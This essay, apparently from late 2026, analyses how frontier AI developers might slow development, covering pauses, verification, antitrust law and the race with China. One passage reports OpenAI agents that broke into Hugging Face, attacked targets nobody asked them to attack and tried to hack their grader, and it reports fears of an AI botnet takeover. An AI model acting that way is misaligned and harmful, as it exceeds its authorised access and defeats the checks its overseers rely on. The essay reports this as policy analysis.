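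The July shutdown worked differently because it affected a service that much of OpenAI's training depended on. Teams could not move their work to another model, so computing power for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while they rebuilt that work for the new environment. To slow its research as a whole, a company therefore has to limit something that nearly all the research needs. A cap on total computing power for research, like the common rule in Gan's model, would do this. Limits on one model can still be useful because they reduce the danger from that model.

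A competitor could easily misread an announcement of either kind. A rival that says it has restricted its best model may still be doing research almost as fast as before. If OpenAI had not published the chart, outsiders would have known that much of Astra's work was on hold, but not that most of the chips had gone to other work.

### Holding back a release

Limiting who can use a finished model may not slow research. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's staff were already using the model, and in the company's March poll they had credited it with a large gain in output.

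The restriction kept a dangerous tool away from most potential attackers and gave defenders time to prepare. It also cost Anthropic sales, and competition raises that cost because disappointed customers can go elsewhere. But the people building the model's successor could still use it. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that holding back a release can even help a company in a race. A restricted launch is therefore good evidence that a developer worries about misuse, but very weak evidence that it is slowing down.

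Anthropic's later delay did affect development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

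This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's summer pause, because Anthropic was not repairing systems that had just failed. The competitive disadvantage looks manageable. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of a rival's agents would grow by about 9% in two weeks and about 30% in six. Anthropic may also lose less than six weeks of progress if it uses the waiting chips for other experiments, as OpenAI did.

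### Does a cautious developer have to stay at the frontier?

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that other companies would carry on. A developer that fell behind would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable systems, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A pause by the most careful company could therefore leave the world less safe than if that company had kept going.

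There is some evidence that developers influence each other. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that two of its safety reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that it took some of its criteria partly from Meta's. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But this influence came from written policies. Others probably noticed these policies because the companies behind them had some of the best models, though nobody has shown that they would have ignored a company six months behind. A competitor can copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one, so this influence can also make policies weaker.

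Pachocki makes a related case for OpenAI. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defensive systems. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The objection is fair when the danger comes from OpenAI's own models, as it did in July. It is weaker when the danger is an attack by someone else's AI, which OpenAI cannot prevent by stopping. But Pachocki also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

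A developer can use the argument for staying at the frontier to justify every step of a race. Suppose it believes that its presence there lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and that each new generation of its models adds one point. Building the next generation looks worthwhile, because it adds one point of risk and preserves a five-point reduction. The same calculation then supports the generation after that. After ten generations, the developer has added about ten points of risk for the same five-point reduction. If several companies each regard themselves as the careful one, they can all reason this way, and each will be part of the competition that the others cite.

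A developer could avoid this by deciding in advance how much total risk it will accept, or at what point it will stop regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's old pledge came closer to such a rule than its present policy does. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level comes close as written, but OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt and also decides when it has met that standard.

OpenAI paused important training for two weeks and still released one of the world's most capable models soon afterwards, so fear of losing influence is a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks. It is a much better reason to refuse a year's delay that no competitor will match, because at the latest rate METR has measured, the tasks that rivals' agents can complete would become about ten times longer over that year.

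## Can rival developers slow down together?

A company that refuses to pause for a year on its own might agree if its rivals paused too. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly supported slower AI development. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their work, but no developers appear to have announced a common limit. Developers have no reliable way to confirm that a rival has slowed down, and US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Chinese developers have not joined in.

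### What a joint pause would require

Anthropic set out its conditions for a joint slowdown or pause in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. If there were a way to check this, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause with the others. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company was in front.

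Anthropic considers detecting that someone is still training easier than verifying that everyone has stopped, but it thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and electricity they use have many ordinary purposes. Cheating is also very tempting, since a developer that continues while the others wait could take the lead.

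A rough calculation shows how good detection would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × (loss if caught) > (1 − *p*) × (gain if not caught)

If gaining the lead is worth three times what a company would lose by getting caught, inspectors must catch more than 75% of cheats to deter cheating. If it is worth ten times as much, they must catch about 91%. Heavier penalties lower these figures, but a company that expects a lasting lead may not care much about a fine.

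Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned a class of ground-launched missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. These missiles had no civilian use, so finding one after the deadline for destroying them would have proved a violation. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Anthropic adds that such arrangements and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long.

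Automated research makes the inspectors' job harder. A rule against large training runs would still allow AI agents to run thousands of small experiments, and their computing looks much like the computing that serves customers. OpenAI's figures from August showed that researchers readily move chips from a restricted model to other work. A joint pause would therefore have to cover all the computing power used for research, and inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for.

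In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed getting that evidence from the chips, which would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that the log matched the chips' records. Somebody would also have to track who owns the chips, to prevent developers from using undeclared ones. The method suits large training runs but would be less useful for deciding whether a thousand small experiments were capability research, safety tests or a customer's project.

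The other main proposal is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators can ask staff what an experiment is for, which may not be clear from a chip's records. But they could not expose a secret project at a developer that had refused to let them in.

Anthropic says a credible pause also needs agreed rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Its own acceleration threshold shows why it matters who decides. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed that threshold by mid-July, and Anthropic announced in November that it had. If the threshold had been the trigger for a joint pause, developers could have spent almost four months arguing about whether the pause had begun. Ending the pause would be just as contentious, because the company with the most to gain from restarting would be the first to judge its safeguards good enough. Someone the companies do not control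 would have to decide when the pause starts and when it ends.

### Pachocki's call and Coxon's resignation

Two insiders raised the subject in the week before Amodei's essay. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down, but he also called recursive self-improvement the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. These positions are consistent only if developers slow down together, because on his account OpenAI could not slow down alone for long without losing its place.

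Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few days later had more effect on the public. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Coxon decided to leave the industry altogether. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reports that Coxon made the charge of gambling with people's lives in a series of social media posts. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate to public attention that week, as anger surged in Congress.

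### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's November estimate for Anthropic supported his claim about the pace, at least for well-specified tasks.

His second reason was the July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared, without claiming to have calculated it, that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere,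 including at Anthropic, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

Amodei then set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
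3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, but evaluators invited by a company can see only what it agrees to show them. Amodei wanted governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment, which would narrow this difference.

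The essay also answers an objection to slowing down that Amodei used to share. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants to give the public more time to debate how society should use AI.

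Amodei defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they had, and said it did not mean a halt to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That seems to conflict with Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to join a pause if others verifiably did. Anthropic might reply that a short, verified pause is one form of pacing, but a rival whose plans depend on what Anthropic does could reasonably ask which statement describes the company's policy.

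Companies would accept a limit on the rate of progress more readily than a pause, but in one respect compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors need to find only one forbidden training run to show that a company has broken a pause, whereas enforcing a rate limit would require them to measure the rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and no company could use such an imprecise measure to prove that it had kept to a limit of 1.5. A workable agreement would have to limit something that evaluators can observe directly, such as computing power or how long a company waits before using a new model.

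### What the other leaders committed to

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk replied within about an hour, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

| Leader | Public response on 12 September | What it committed the company to |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | The essay | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals do |
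| Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Access for outside evaluators |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct and said the details needed work | Nothing specific |

None of the four gave a rate of progress, a limit on computing power or a date by which the slowdown would start. Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis by accepting evaluators. Gibson reports that he also told staff OpenAI was considering slowing development. He told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a listing is a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of his priorities than a post. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's research, which can continue at the same speed while the company stays private.

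Hassabis chaired Google DeepMind but no longer ran it, so his endorsement is weak evidence of what the laboratory's management would do. Berkowitz describes Anthropic as a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk was not purely a competitor. That business connection doesn't explain his agreement, since Anthropic might need less capacity if it slowed down.

The shared position was still new. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare agreement between the major laboratories but noted that they still faced pressure to speed up. A developer that had assumed every competitor wanted to go as fast as possible had now learned that this was wrong, but it still didn't know what any of them would do if another abandoned the shared position.

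### Could the companies simply have slowed down?

In a post that Saturday night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the announcements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

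The dare was fair because a company can delay its own training without anyone's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have since partly met it by delaying some training for a matter of weeks, though Amodei had hoped for a year or two. The short delays don't show that the two companies were insincere, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on has good reason not to delay longer.

The charge of self-interest has a stronger basis in Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A universal slowdown could preserve its lead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf accepted that a commercial race is dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and to giving Amodei so much say in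 how it would do so.

Amodei's later proposals address some of this. In November he asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules purely for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI's June proposal, by comparison, would have replaced state laws on the same risks.

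Even so, fixed costs such as audits are a greater burden for a small developer than for Anthropic. A law could reduce that problem by applying only to companies that train the largest models. Karpf's complaint about who decides would still apply until someone other than the companies set the limits.

President Trump opposed the idea from the start. The Times of Israel reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for what he saw as exaggerated concerns about AI. His administration later dismissed the companies' request for relief from antitrust law as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This opposition blocks the second and third steps of Amodei's plan, which both need the US government.

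Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was also on the other side. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Nvidia sells the chips that a limit on computing power would restrict, and Anthropic wants the government to stop sales of the most advanced ones to China. Huang's commercial interest is at least as clear as Amodei's, but neither man's interest determines whether he is right.

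### Would China catch up?

Amodei acknowledged that his own plan is limited because democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead those in authoritarian countries, mainly China. If they slowed by more, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

The limit applies to the total delay, however gradually the leader slows down. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction *f* of what it was, while the follower keeps going at the leader's old speed. Then

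time until the follower draws level = *L* / (1 − *f*)

A developer with a three-month lead stays ahead for six months if it slows to half speed, or for 30 months if it slows to 90% of its old speed. In both cases, by the time its rival catches up, it is three months behind where it would otherwise have been, so the lead allows only three months of extra safety work.

The real US lead in public models may be close to three months. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for downloadable models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. US companies' unreleased models may extend their real lead, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. On these figures, the lead would give US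 companies well under the year or two that Amodei wanted.

Chip restrictions could let a leader slow down for longer before losing its lead. If they held the follower to 80% of the leader's original speed, a leader that slowed to half speed with the same three-month head start would keep its lead for ten months and gain five months of delay. A leader that slowed only to 80% would never lose its lead. This explains why Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, followed the essay with a call to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it describes as the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

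The calculation also assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Followers copy published methods and learn from the leader's models, so if the leader slowed down, they would probably slow down somewhat too, which would make the limit less strict than Amodei suggests.

Some critics think any slowdown is too risky. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that the priority is to win. On the other side, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

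The answer depends on whether AI research speeds itself up enough to make a lead of a few months permanent. If it doesn't, the follower would only be a few months ahead in some products, and Bauschard's questions would be hard to answer. If it does, that is also when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous to the country that reaches it first. So someone who fears a Chinese lead for this reason has an equally strong reason to want the research to go slowly.

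Chinese developers have said little in public to support a joint slowdown. Berkowitz wrote the day after the essay that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment", and no leading Chinese developer appears to have endorsed pacing since. Their silence is weak evidence of what they would do, because no one had offered them terms and a company that is behind has less reason to volunteer. But Anthropic's June conditions require developers in several countries to take part, and without at least one Chinese company the proposal is an American slowdown that can last only while American developers are ahead.

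### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that breaks the law can face criminal charges, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

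Sharing safety information usually leaves competition intact. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that an attack gets past its monitoring, both can fix the problem and still try to build the better product. But if they agree that neither will release a better model before March, customers lose an improvement that competition would have given them. That agreement resembles a limit on output, even if its purpose is safety.

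US authorities have objected to similar agreements before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. The court held that a professional body can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

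Governments can avoid the antitrust problem by limiting the pace of AI development themselves. A company that obeys a limit set by federal law has not made an agreement with its competitors, and the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together for a law. A company can also decide on its own to slow down. A public promise to pause if particular rivals do the same is a more difficult case. If the rivals then paused, a court might treat the exchange as an agreement, even though it all happened in public. Anthropic's June statement comes fairly close to such a promise.

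Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported on 18 September. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The case still appears to be at an early stage. Four rivals taking the same position in one day looks suspicious, but they were responding to a published essay and gave no common terms. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to include facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The suit could still discourage the companies from discussing anything more specific.

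Reports differ on how much legal relief they want. The same Associated Press report says Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Law360 describes a bid for a broad exemption that would let the companies slow development together. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. He is right about most exchanges of safety information, but that doesn't help with the second step of Amodei's plan, parts of which Amodei acknowledges are legally difficult without government support.

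Few specialists favour a formal antitrust exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most of those who answered opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest a way to structure safety talks until the federal government offers better leadership. The two federal antitrust agencies set a precedent for guidance in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal trouble. A similar statement would reassure safety teams at AI companies, but it probably could not protect an agreement on pace, because guidance doesn't change the law or bind the subscribers who are suing.

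### What the companies have done since September

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) predicted within days of the agreement that putting it into practice would be the hard part. The table compares the three developers that have disclosed the most.

| Developer | Outside evaluators | Models released after the essay | Stated change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators have started work | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November | At least six weeks' delay to pretraining; 14-day wait before new models help build later ones |
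| OpenAI | Promised; no public start date apparent | A newer version of Astra, GPT-6.2, in use by November | Halt to training and evaluating its most capable models, reportedly in September |
| Google | No promise in Hassabis's response | Four Gemini 4 models, from 13 October to 18 November | None apparent |

Musk does not appear to have followed his post with any commitment from SpaceXAI.

The releases don't prove that the companies broke their word, because Amodei had said progress would "still seem fast" and a model released in October had probably been in development before the essay. Because of this delay between development and release, METR's November finding that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months can't show whether anyone had slowed down. At that rate, horizons would grow by about 70% between 12 September and 5 December. A slowdown might not be visible in public models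 until well into 2027.

Evaluator access is easier to judge. Anthropic has begun to provide it, as promised, which puts it ahead of its competitors. But access can be limited. METR's team, for example, could not use unreleased models during its autumn assessment, which started a month before the essay, so it had less access than employees who work on those models. Whether the new evaluators have a badge will matter less than whether they can test an internal model and publish what they find.

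Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one of these measures designed for automated research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen it over time. If building a successor takes 90 days, the wait lengthens each cycle to 104 days and slows the company by about 13%. If AI shortened the work to seven days, each cycle would take 21 days, and the company would progress at a third of the speed it could without the wait. However good the AI became, the company could complete at most 26 cycles a year.

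The wait is therefore a small burden now and would matter most in a runaway process. That makes it a sensible rule to adopt early, and competitors could copy it without much sacrifice. Evaluators could also check it by comparing dates, without measuring the pace of research. Its main weakness is the definition of a new frontier model, because a company that improved one model a little every day might never trigger the rule. The wait is also useful only if somebody uses the 14 days for testing.

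Anthropic and OpenAI both announced restraint on 30 November. Each described its own decisions and set no terms for the other. If companies keep publishing their delays, each can still see that others are giving something up too, and the law allows this as long as they decide separately.

The US government has encouraged AI companies without setting limits on them. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says it also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord may make outside checks more common, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police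 yourselves". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Contacts with China have done even less to address research. In September the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always stay under human control. Taken literally, that would rule out fully autonomous self-improvement,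 but neither government has said how it would apply the principle to a laboratory.

Congress may go further after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the new Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a law would bind every US developer at once and remove the antitrust problem. It would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
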